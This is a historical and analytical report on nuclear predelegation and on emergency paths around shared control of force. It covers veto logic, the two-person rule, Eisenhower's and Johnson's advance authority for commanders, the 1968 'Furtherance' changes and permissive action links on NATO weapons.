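# Nuclear predelegation and emergency bypass of shared control over force

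## What a distributed veto is and what an emergency path does to it

Under a distributed veto, nobody can use force unless several separate people or bodies agree. Organizations that control dangerous things often have such a rule. For example, two officers may have to turn two keys, or a minister may have to approve what a commander proposes. Because one of these people may be dead or out of contact when the others need an answer, most organizations also have an emergency path, a second rule that lets fewer or different people act in an emergency. The condition that opens this path is its trigger.

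The best-known emergency paths concern nuclear weapons. Under predelegation, a head of government authorizes a subordinate in advance to use a nuclear weapon under stated conditions without further orders, as President Eisenhower did for certain American commanders in the late 1950s. Similar paths exist in hospital record systems, air defence against hijacked airliners, the custody of cryptographic keys, and uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their operators. The difficulty with all of them is that a path that works when the other parties cannot answer may also work when they can answer and would have refused.

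### Authority and ability

Authority is the right to order a weapon's use, and ability is the physical means of using it, including any codes and keys it needs. Different people can hold them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the President is the "sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". But the President depends on crews in silos, aircraft and submarines to fire one.

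Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), points out that American missile submarine crews in the Cold War could have fired their weapons after losing all contact with political leaders, and that British crews still can. He argues that every nuclear state gives its military the ability to use the weapons at some point, and that states differ in when they do it. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, explains that political leaders must hand over the weapons before any strike because military operators have to deliver them. He sorts states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one.

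Pakistan illustrates the difference between the ability to fire and the authority to fire. Narang thinks it probably gives its units the ability early. In peacetime it keeps its short-range missiles under tight central control, but once it sends them towards the front, few physical barriers may remain to stop a battery from firing, although the battery would still nominally need an order.

An emergency path that transfers the authority to use force usually has to transfer the ability too. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that predelegation is meant for when commanders have lost all contact with the political leadership. A coded lock would defeat that purpose if only the leadership held the code, so the commander must already have everything a legitimate launch order requires. But the commander can then also make an unauthorized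 order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Compliance with the written conditions, such as an attack in progress or a president out of reach, therefore depends on the commander's integrity. Feaver and Geers consider the risk tolerable as long as commanders honour the terms, and note that the nuclear establishment spends heavily on making sure they do.

### Custody, the two-person rule and the quorum

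Custody ordinarily means physical possession of a weapon, warhead or key. The Department of Defense defines it a little more broadly, as responsibility for controlling weapons, moving them and granting access to them. Whoever has custody of a weapon can refuse its use by keeping it locked up. For example, under the Department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), an American unit keeps each American bomb assigned to allied aircraft until valid orders have arrived through both the American and NATO channels, before transferring it to the allied unit that will fly it.

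The two-person rule applies the same thinking to everyone who handles a weapon. According to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it is meant to ensure that no lone individual can carry out an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure. Units mark out "no-lone zones" where at least two authorized people must be present. Both must be certified as personally reliable, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly, and each has a duty to stop one. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes how engineers built the rule into missile silos, with two keys too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. The second person checks the procedure and is not asked to judge whether the strike is wise.

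Even this rule has an emergency path. Air Force personnel may depart from it when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report the departure to a supervisor at once. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies. The Department of Defense also allows emergency departures from its safety rules in general, but American units must still keep custody of a weapon until they receive a valid order to transfer it to an ally, and nobody may expend a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. An airman alone with a bomb in a burning hangar may therefore move it or do whatever else will make it safe, but he may not use it without such an order.

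Under a quorum, or m-of-n rule, any m people out of a group of n can act together. For example, a safe with three keyholders might open for any two of them. If m is less than n, the group can still act when one member is absent, but for the same reason no single member can block the others. Each member has a veto only if m equals n.

### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the underlying tension its usual name, the "always/never dilemma", and described it in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017), his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating surprise attack. An adversary who believed that a well-designed first strike could leave the arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. Yet the weapons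 must never go off by accident or without authority, because a single detonation might set off an escalation that nobody could halt.

The two demands compete because measures that serve one tend to damage the other. Feaver's example is predelegation, which can thwart an enemy's plan for a first strike but raises the risk that someone will use a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle. Arceneaux describes the same conflict in how weapons are stored. A state that fears decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation, may keep its weapons fully assembled, which removes some barriers to unwanted use. A state that fears its own officers more may keep its weapons in pieces, but it then needs longer to respond and is easier to disarm. Arceneaux also notes that unauthorized use need not involve a rogue officer. A commander about to lose his position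 to enemy troops might fire without permission to avoid losing the weapons.

Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Some measures that keep elected leaders in charge make the other two demands harder to satisfy together.

In these terms, an emergency path strengthens "always" but weakens "never" to some degree. An organization cannot reliably avoid this by refusing to have one, because it may have an unwritten path that its rules do not provide. Feaver told the senators about a "paradox of control", in which the more tightly senior levels restrict their subordinates, even to the point where the subordinates cannot do their jobs, the stronger the incentive to invent work-arounds that the senior levels may not know about or fully understand.

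### Who holds a veto

In what game theorists call a simple game, every coalition, meaning any set of players, either wins or loses. Lecture notes at Paris Dauphine, a French university, define a veto player as one without whom all the others together still lose. This is equivalent to belonging to every winning coalition, because extra support never turns a win into a loss, so if all the others together lose, any smaller group without the veto player loses too. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are the standard example. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025), a paper on constitutions that pair an ordinary voting rule with an extraordinary one, uses the same idea. In that paper, a rule contains a veto if its minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left, all have at least one member in common.

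A veto is stronger than influence. In an example from Moravian University's *A Look at Power*, five parties in a parliament hold 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 65. The largest party is critical to many coalitions, but it has no veto because the other four have 81 votes in total and can pass a motion over its objection.

In shared control over force, a winning coalition is a set of parties who can together authorize its use, and a veto holder is a party whose agreement is required on every available route to authorization. To compare cases, this report counts an emergency path as one more winning coalition, which is an extension of the definition made here and not a result from game theory.

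Suppose that A, B and C must all agree before anyone can use a weapon. The only winning coalition is the one containing all three, so each of them has a veto. Now suppose a new rule lets A act alone in an emergency, and A decides when there is one. A is now a winning coalition of one. Because B and C do not belong to it, they lose their vetoes and only A keeps one. This is true even though the ordinary rule still lists B and C, and A may go on consulting them for years. Game theorists call a player in A's new position a "dictator", meaning a player who wins alone.

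If the rule instead requires B to certify the emergency before A can act, the emergency coalition consists of A and B. They keep their vetoes because both the ordinary and emergency routes require their participation, but C loses his.

Adding a route can never create a veto holder, because a party must be on the new route as well as all the old ones to have a veto. But it can easily remove every veto holder. If a field commander, D, can act alone on his own declaration, one route needs A, B and C while the other needs only D, so nobody has a veto, not even A. Predelegation has the same structure, with the head of government in place of A, B and C. The leader who signs the instructions can no longer be sure of preventing a launch by withholding an order, unless the commander's authority, and the means that go with it, lapse whenever the leader is available to refuse.

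The effect of an emergency path depends on who controls its trigger. In the first version, B and C are in a weak position because A can trigger the path by declaring an emergency. If a third party or a sensor decides when there is an emergency, B and C keep their vetoes the rest of the time, and the value of those vetoes depends on how reliably the third party or sensor distinguishes emergencies from ordinary days. B can also keep a veto if A's request takes effect only after a waiting period during which B may cancel it. B's silence then counts as consent, so B must learn of the request and be able to respond in time. The definition also assumes that each party chooses freely whether to agree, so B's veto is only a formality if B certifies whatever A asks for.

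### Where refusal lies in the American nuclear system

The American nuclear system differs from A, B and C because no committee votes on a launch. In terms of authority, the President alone is already a winning coalition. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the United States Congress, the President may ask for advice but needs nobody's concurrence to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. He would join a conference to authenticate the order and to see that the President was fully informed.

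The system's designers intended this because missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide.

Apart from the President's own veto, the power to refuse was a matter of practical ability, shared among units with custody of the weapons, officials who held the codes, crews at the controls, and allied governments whose forces would deliver some of the bombs. Crews and commanders are required to obey only legal orders, which gives them grounds to object, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. Feaver treats it as an open question whether the people at the launch controls would carry out their task, given what they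 now know about nuclear war. He still regards their presence as a safeguard, and says that every generation of strategic leaders has thought it foolhardy to remove humans from the launch sequence.

Such refusals are weaker than a vote. A crew that declines to turn its keys cannot countermand the President, and if other crews have the same order, it holds back only its own weapons. Emergency paths in a system like this change who holds the things needed for a launch, such as codes, without changing any rule about voting. When a commander receives the codes in advance, the official who would otherwise have had to release them can no longer refuse.

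### Seven questions to ask of an emergency path

The same seven questions can be put to a missile force, a hospital or a drone.

1. Who may open the path? It may be a named person, whoever holds a certain post, or a machine.

2. On whose evidence? Sometimes the person who opens the path also supplies the evidence, as when an airman judges that a weapon is in immediate danger. A separate certifier or a sensor puts the judgement elsewhere.

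3. What does it unlock? The emergency exception to the two-person rule removes the need for a companion and leaves the need for a launch order untouched. Predelegation unlocks the weapon's use.

4. For how long? A path can close after a fixed time or when the emergency ends, or it can stay open until somebody closes it. The Air Force sets no time limit on its exception and relies on the immediate report.

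5. Who can stop it? An objector needs notice, time and a working channel as well as the right to object.

6. Who knows it exists? Feaver and Geers see a trade-off in nuclear predelegation, since some publicity helps deterrence and too much helps an enemy to defeat the system. Knowledge is also a hazard inside the organization. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

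7. How does anyone withdraw it? In principle, Feaver and Geers write, nuclear authority should return to civilian hands as soon as reliable contact with the President or a successor resumes, but they expect this to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. A commander who has lost contact with Washington, and then hears an unfamiliar voice claiming to speak for a new president, must decide whether to believe it.

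## Advance nuclear authority for American commanders

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a way to restrain the military. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after an American crew bombed Nagasaki. General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, wrote that day that the military should not drop a third bomb on Japan without the President's express authority. Three years later President Truman told his Secretary of Defense that he did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop an atomic bomb. In September 1948 the National Security Council, the President's committee of senior foreign and defence officials, made it formal policy that only the President could decide to use nuclear weapons.

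A Soviet attack on Washington might have killed or cut off President Eisenhower, the only person who could order a reply. Between 1956 and 1959 he therefore gave a small number of generals and admirals authority to use nuclear weapons without asking him. The government kept this so quiet that scholars began writing about it only in the early 1980s. In March 1998 the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, published documents on it in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Censors have removed long passages from most of the documents, so parts of the story are still guesswork.

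### Eisenhower drafts the instructions

The President and the Bomb's *Basic National Security Policy* quotes the 1956 statement of national security policy, which left the President to decide what authorization to give in advance. He gave the first such authorization that year, for defence against air attack on the United States, where approaching bombers might leave no time to call Washington.

Sources disagree about when the authority was approved. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a September 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, gives 18 April 1956. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave 19 April in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, and the National Security Archive puts the approval in "late 1956". The Archive may have had in mind the revised procedures for the authority, which the Joint Chiefs dated to 7 December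 1956.

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. According to Lay, it kept the provision for air attack and added attack by sea. It also covered the defence of American forces abroad and in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The President could extend the authority no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The authorization would take effect only after the Department of Defense had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them.

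In *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, describes an early draft from February 1957 that let a commander act if he could not get a decision from the President or judged that there was no time to get one. The commander could not use nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to defend minor forces, could use no more than he needed, and had to report to the President immediately afterwards. Wellerstein considers the circumstances the draft covered very broad.

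The detailed instructions took more than two years, largely because Eisenhower kept sending them back. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. In September his special assistant, Gordon Gray, spent about an hour and a half taking him through the next version. Gray, in *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, recorded the changes he wanted:

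- The draft gave, as an example of an attack that might justify nuclear weapons, a submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. Eisenhower emphatically rejected it. There were other ways of dealing with a submarine, he said, and he compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea.
- He did not want an attack on American forces abroad to authorize a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union unless it also involved or threatened the continental United States.
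- He wanted to approve by name or post any lower commander who might receive the authority.
- He refused to accept the section on retaliation without a means of authentication. He recalled the Orson Welles broadcast, the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that some listeners took for news, and he wanted it to be very clear that a commander knew for a fact that a nuclear attack had occurred.
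- He wanted commanders to act only when time and circumstances "clearly" ruled out a decision by the President. The word survives in the Joint Chiefs' text, and Feaver and Geers took the title of their chapter from that sentence.

Eisenhower did not think the written text was enough, so in November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. The National Security Archive dates his first approval of the general instructions to early 1959 and the orders to individual commanders to the end of that year. Revisions continued until May 1960.

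### The limits, and the gap they left

Burr (2001), who published the instructions for the Archive, describes three main limits. First, the authority applied only in listed situations, which included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, a major assault on an area that major American forces occupied abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Lesser border incidents and skirmishes did not qualify. Second, Eisenhower expected only six or seven commanders to read the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody else. Third, the authority was temporary. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which contains the orders for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the long-range bomber and missile force, the Joint Chiefs described it as effective only until it was possible to communicate with the President or whoever was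 acting for him.

Such a time limit restores the President's veto, at least on paper. Whether it would have worked depended on how a commander decided that he was out of contact. The Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to identify in advance every possible means of communication. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communications were impossible. The censored lines around this order may have contained further tests. In the text that remains, a loss of communications both excuses the commander from asking the President and counts as evidence of the attack. Eisenhower had asked Gray for something stricter, since an officer can lose contact with Washington for many reasons.

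The same orders required the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This left one chance to undo a mistake, which would not be possible with missiles because they cannot be recalled after launch.

The more serious gap was that the instructions also covered attacks without nuclear weapons. In December 1958 Eisenhower asked whether they applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Gray told him that they applied to any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Burr writes that if troops from the Soviet Union and its allies had suddenly overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander could have started a nuclear war himself.

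If an enemy submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, Eisenhower asked, would the commander decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force? He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident that he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, answered that the text set out only principles and that the President would approve separate instructions for each commander. Eisenhower let the matter drop. Burr thinks he tolerated the risk because American and NATO plans already assumed early use of nuclear weapons in a large European war, and because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

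At the same meeting Eisenhower approved a plan to spread nuclear weapons more widely among American forces. He said he sensed an increasing lack of control over the weapons. General Nathan Twining, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that dispersal reduced control, but said weapons kept elsewhere might not reach a commander in time. The plan put more weapons within reach of commanders whom the instructions authorized to act in an emergency.

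### What allied governments could refuse

Many of these weapons were in other countries, whose governments expected a say in their use. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, worried that the instructions were bound to leak. He told Eisenhower that allied governments would then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons, or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the number of people who could read the instructions.

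The State Department and the Department of Defense also argued over whether a commander defending American troops abroad must respect agreements with the host country. Eisenhower decided that the commander must. The Joint Chiefs therefore made both the defence of forces on foreign soil and retaliation from it "subject to applicable agreements or understandings, if any". The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* repeats the condition for the European commander.

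This gave allies less than it seems to. Lay noticed that, in the new wording, one paragraph no longer required "the consent of the country sovereign over the territory involved". A commander now needed a government's consent only if an existing agreement required it. Eisenhower did not object when Gray pointed this out. He had also told the State Department to review the agreements and, where the Secretary thought fit, to seek changes to any that hindered American forces from defending themselves.

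The agreements also had emergency exceptions. According to Knight-Boyle, Truman repeatedly refused to promise the British government a veto. In 1952 he accepted only that the use of British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Under a 1958 agreement, the two governments would take "every possible step" to consult, again depending on circumstances. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO partners that they would consult them "if time permits". The allies were worried about an attack sudden enough to let an American commander act without the President, and such an attack would almost certainly also have been sudden enough to excuse him from consulting a prime minister.

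### How far down the authority went

Eisenhower opposed letting commanders pass their authority to subordinates without his approval. According to the National Security Archive, he had in mind officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe. The best-known evidence that commanders did so anyway comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a RAND Corporation analyst and later leaked the Pentagon Papers.

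In his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, had authority to act when he was out of contact with Washington. Radio links between Felt's headquarters in Hawaii and Washington failed for part of every day. According to Ellsberg, Felt had given the same authority to the commanders directly below him. Their ships and bases in the western Pacific also regularly lost contact with Hawaii, so on an ordinary day of bad reception several officers might each have been able to conclude that the decision had passed to him.

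The story about Felt rests on Ellsberg's testimony, though other documents make parts of it plausible. Burr says that commanders other than those of SAC, Europe and the Atlantic were also authorized, and the Pacific commander was among the recipients of the revised instructions in 1968. The 1957 authorization also allowed delegation as far down as a fleet commander. But the declassified papers contain no order from Felt, and Eisenhower's insistence on approving each such delegation suggests that Felt would have exceeded his instructions if he acted without permission.

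Ellsberg had told reporters some of this long before. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report, includes his claim that he had seen authorization for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's own handwriting. He also described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who "felt he could order these planes into action". The major's belief matters in a crisis, but it is not evidence that anyone had authorized him. Officers contradicted Ellsberg at the time. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, had told a House subcommittee in 1976 that he seriously doubted whether Eisenhower had delegated his authority. The documents have since proved Miller wrong.

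Blair (2020) separately supports the general claim in *Loose cannons*, writing that senior commanders passed the authority on to generals and admirals, usually of two-star rank. Bruce Blair served in a Minuteman missile launch crew in the 1970s, supported SAC's airborne command post and later spent decades studying nuclear command. A former superior who became SAC's deputy commander under President Reagan told Blair after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out strategic attack at his own discretion.

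### Kennedy, Johnson and Bundy's four emergencies

Ten days after President Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in writing that under the instructions Kennedy had inherited, a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the President. Kennedy left the instructions in force throughout the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

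Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, raised a different objection in January 1963. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the President should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's predelegation instructions. Johnson did so on 26 March, understanding the new version to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. The available documents do not explain why McNamara changed his mind, if he did.

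That September, the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* gave Johnson a summary of the instructions. It is the clearest account of who could do what under them.

| Emergency | Who may act | Must the commander first seek the President? | What he may hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Commanders defending the country | No, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
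| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Commanders of naval and air forces | No, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Authorized senior commanders, including the head of SAC | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The commander of the forces under attack | Yes, by every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

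The two defensive emergencies removed the President's veto most completely. A commander could fire without calling a President who was awake and within reach of a telephone, because, as Bundy wrote, commanders had latitude to decide when the delay would be excessive. Nobody else had to certify the emergency, so the person who wanted to use the weapon also decided whether the exception applied. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was a "very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. That belief is easier to accept for a warhead that explodes over the Arctic Ocean than for one over Canada or an American port, and an opponent who lost submarines to nuclear depth charges might not have considered the attack any less serious.

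The rules on retaliation and on assaults overseas did more to preserve the President's ability to refuse, because a commander had to try to reach him first. But commanders overseas could stop trying once the attempt endangered their forces. A general losing a battle in Germany would have had to decide how long to wait on the telephone while his troops' survival was at stake.

Bundy wrote his summary in response to the presidential election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had been making statements about predelegation, and on 16 September 1964 Johnson answered in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. On 22 September Bundy advised him privately that he could hold to this position, but that it was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". Bundy preferred a statement admitting that presidential instructions already existed for some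 very specialized contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Voters therefore heard that one man controlled the weapons, although several officers held written authority to use them. Almost nobody outside the government knew about the instructions, so any legal or political check that depended on Congress or the public knowing about them could not work.

### What "Furtherance" changed in 1968

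By 1964 the instructions were code-named "Furtherance". On 14 October 1968, during a series of meetings mainly about Vietnam, Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed three changes to them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) is brief, but it shows how drastic the earlier orders had become, at least as Clifford understood them.

Under those orders, if an attack had killed the President or nobody could find him, the response was a full nuclear strike against both the Soviet Union and China. Clifford proposed allowing a strike on either country alone, and allowing a limited strike, since the original attack might be small or accidental. He also proposed answering a conventional attack with a conventional reply, "not nuclear as is now in the plan". The third change replaced the single instruction document with two. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy,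 told Johnson that the existing arrangement "was dangerous". The military chiefs in the room all agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, regards the second change as a step towards a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. That change appears to have closed the gap that had worried Eisenhower ten years earlier, when he asked about the torpedoed carrier. The change in the size of the response only partly addressed McNamara's fear of accidents. A commander could still mistake an accident for an attack, but his orders no longer committed him to destroying two countries in response.

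In 1964 Bundy described the authorized retaliation as an attack on the Soviet Union and did not mention China, but in 1968 Clifford spoke of a full response against both. Bundy may have left China out for brevity. Quarles had told Eisenhower in 1958 that a limit on attacking the Soviet Union did not rule out an attack on China, and the first general nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, treated the Communist countries as a single set of targets. Burr's explanation is that the 1964 instructions probably had no explicit provision for sparing China, although later versions of the war plan let a president do so. The orders may also have changed between 1964 and 1968, since officials exchanged papers about "Furtherance" from 1965 to 1967 that remain largely secret.

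The new second document was a guide to American agreements with foreign governments. It listed the countries that held NATO nuclear stockpiles, hosted American bases or had arrangements for consultation. Commanders already had to obey any agreements that applied, and now they had a summary of them. The revised instructions also explained how a commander's "personal authority" to act for the President would pass to someone else if he was unavailable.

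Even the existence of these changes stayed secret for decades. The State Department's official history printed the record of the meeting, *Notes of Meeting* (1968), with all three proposals blanked out, and its version still omits them. The Archive obtained the full text in November 2012, nine years after first requesting it.

### The argument for predelegation

The case for giving commanders this authority starts from the fact that deterrence requires someone to be able to order retaliation. Blair, a launch officer for part of the 1970s, writes that it was doubtful anyone could. American war games assumed that communications would survive, but a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have destroyed the links between the President and the forces, no matter how many weapons were still intact. Command posts on the ground were vulnerable. The only one likely to survive was an aircraft that Strategic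 Air Command kept permanently in the air with a general on board, and even that might have stopped working within minutes or hours.

An enemy who knows that a general in an aircraft will inherit the decision gains much less by killing the President. The President can also take longer to respond to a report of incoming missiles, because others could still fire if he were killed. Blair, a critic of predelegation, grants both points. The presidential line of succession does not solve the problem by itself, since many of the successors also work in Washington. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, observed in 1981 that apart from the Secretaries of State and Defense they were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command.

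Secrecy weakened this argument considerably because, as Ellsberg pointed out, predelegation cannot deter an enemy from attacking the capital if the enemy does not know about it. Dulles's concern about allies and Johnson's concern about voters both favored secrecy, so the government kept the risks of predelegation while giving up some of its deterrent value. Soviet planners may have guessed that predelegation existed. Even if they had not, the instructions would still have helped to ensure retaliation if deterrence had failed.

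Feaver objects, however, that predelegation makes unauthorized or confused use more likely. Blair writes that launch officers like him could not have told whether the President had authorized an order, and that a launch could have followed the President's advance guidance even though he did not want it. This last problem is probably the deepest one with predelegation, because a President deciding in 1959 about an emergency in 1962 cannot know what he would think once he saw it.

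The strength of the objection depends on how likely each failure was. No commander is known to have used or tried to use the authority, and Eisenhower had great confidence that none would misuse it. But the period offered few tests of the conditions he wrote the instructions for, because no enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders weighed the same risks and refused to delegate in advance. According to Blair (2014), predelegation was anathema in their centralized political culture, and they built the semi-automatic Perimeter system instead.

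### The rollback of about 1993 and what remains unknown

The documentary record is thinner after 1968. Johnson's staff passed the "Furtherance" papers to the incoming Nixon administration, but Burr found nothing to show whether Nixon kept or changed the policy. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed the authorization with some modifications. Blair writes that every Cold War president from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority in advance.

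Blair also reports that President Clinton and his Defense Secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled predelegation back in about 1993. He learned of it from generals who had held senior nuclear posts, and Perry confirmed it to him. No declassified order has appeared. By Blair's account, Clinton and Perry withdrew the commanders' authority but did not collect the codes the military already held, which left commanders much of their ability to use nuclear weapons. An officer who did so without permission after the rollback would have been disobeying the President, which might not have been true before.

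It is unclear how complete the rollback was. In March 1998, when the Archive released its first documents, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed. A senior National Security Council official declined to comment. The sources may have meant a narrow remaining authority, such as for air defence, or arrangements that Clinton had already ended.

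Official affirmations of the President's sole authority, the latest of which Knight-Boyle dates to 2024, do not rule out predelegation, because a president who delegates is using his own authority. Johnson claimed sole control in 1964 while the predelegation instructions were in force.

Burr also raises the possibility that plans for the continuity of government have replaced predelegation. Officials began developing these plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan to ensure that a lawful successor to the President would survive an attack. If the plans work, a civilian will be there to make the decision, so a general won't need to. Blair, however, doubted that the command system would last long enough to deliver anyone's order. He expected that if a president chose to absorb an attack before retaliating, the officials on the emergency call would almost certainly ask whether to delegate the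 authority then and there.

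## Coded locks, missile submarines and sealed orders

The instructions that Eisenhower and Johnson approved restrained commanders only as far as the commanders obeyed them. An officer who misread the conditions would still have had working weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) builds the restraint into the weapon with a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The earliest PALs were three-number combination locks, and later versions had five numbers so that two people could each know only part of the sequence. Some modern PALs need 12 digits and disable the weapon after several wrong entries.

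Suppose a crew has custody of a bomb and a distant headquarters has the code. Neither can arm the bomb without the other, so each has a veto, and the headquarters keeps its veto even if the crew mutinies. If the headquarters worries about losing contact and sends the crew the code in advance, it loses its veto, because the crew can then arm the bomb alone. The lock would still stop a thief who doesn't know the code, and an inspector would still find it in place.

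### American weapons on allied aircraft

The United States first ordered these locks in large numbers because of how it shared weapons with its European allies. It had supplied bombs and warheads for allied aircraft and missiles, and American law required it to keep custody of them until hostilities began. In April 1962 officials from the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for making the weapons, inspected ten sites. An observer, apparently from the State Department, described the inspections in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962).

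At a West German air base, aircraft stood loaded with nuclear bombs, ready to go within fifteen minutes. One American custodian with a pistol stood beside each plane, and a German guard with a machine pistol stood almost next to him. The American could use his pistol only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A painted circle around each plane marked a no-lone zone, where two Americans were originally supposed to watch each other. By 1962, the German guard was watching the American instead. Once a plane was on alert, the pilot only had to complete a final arming step in the air.

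The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had more safeguards. At each launch position an American officer wore the keys that allowed the crew to fuel three missiles and prepare them for firing. Another officer, apparently from the host country, kept a separate firing key in a safe and would take it out only on an authenticated order from NATO's military headquarters. Only a special staff of American officers there set the missiles' targets. The observer thought these measures would stop most unauthorized use, but not a deliberate launch by the host country's own forces, who could remove the American officer and eventually reach the electrical circuit. The Americans could not get to the warheads unless the host country's crew lowered the missiles to the ground, and he called American custody of the warheads "essentially symbolic".

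He also noticed that American control was strictest in the storage bunkers, which had no means of launching the warheads, and weakest at the alert sites. Overall, he concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the loaded weapons without American consent. He thought it prudent to assume that a commander in a crisis would use everything he had. The law and the agreements gave the United States a veto, but enforcing it at the alert sites depended on a man with a pistol who had orders not to fire it.

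### The 1962 order and its emergency path

President Kennedy and Bundy had stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The White House order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters. This option would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected the work to finish in August 1964.

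The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, had asked two consultants to look into the locks in 1960 and later recommended electronic devices to the President. By the time it was considering funding for the devices, it feared the government might put them in every weapon system before anyone had experience operating them.

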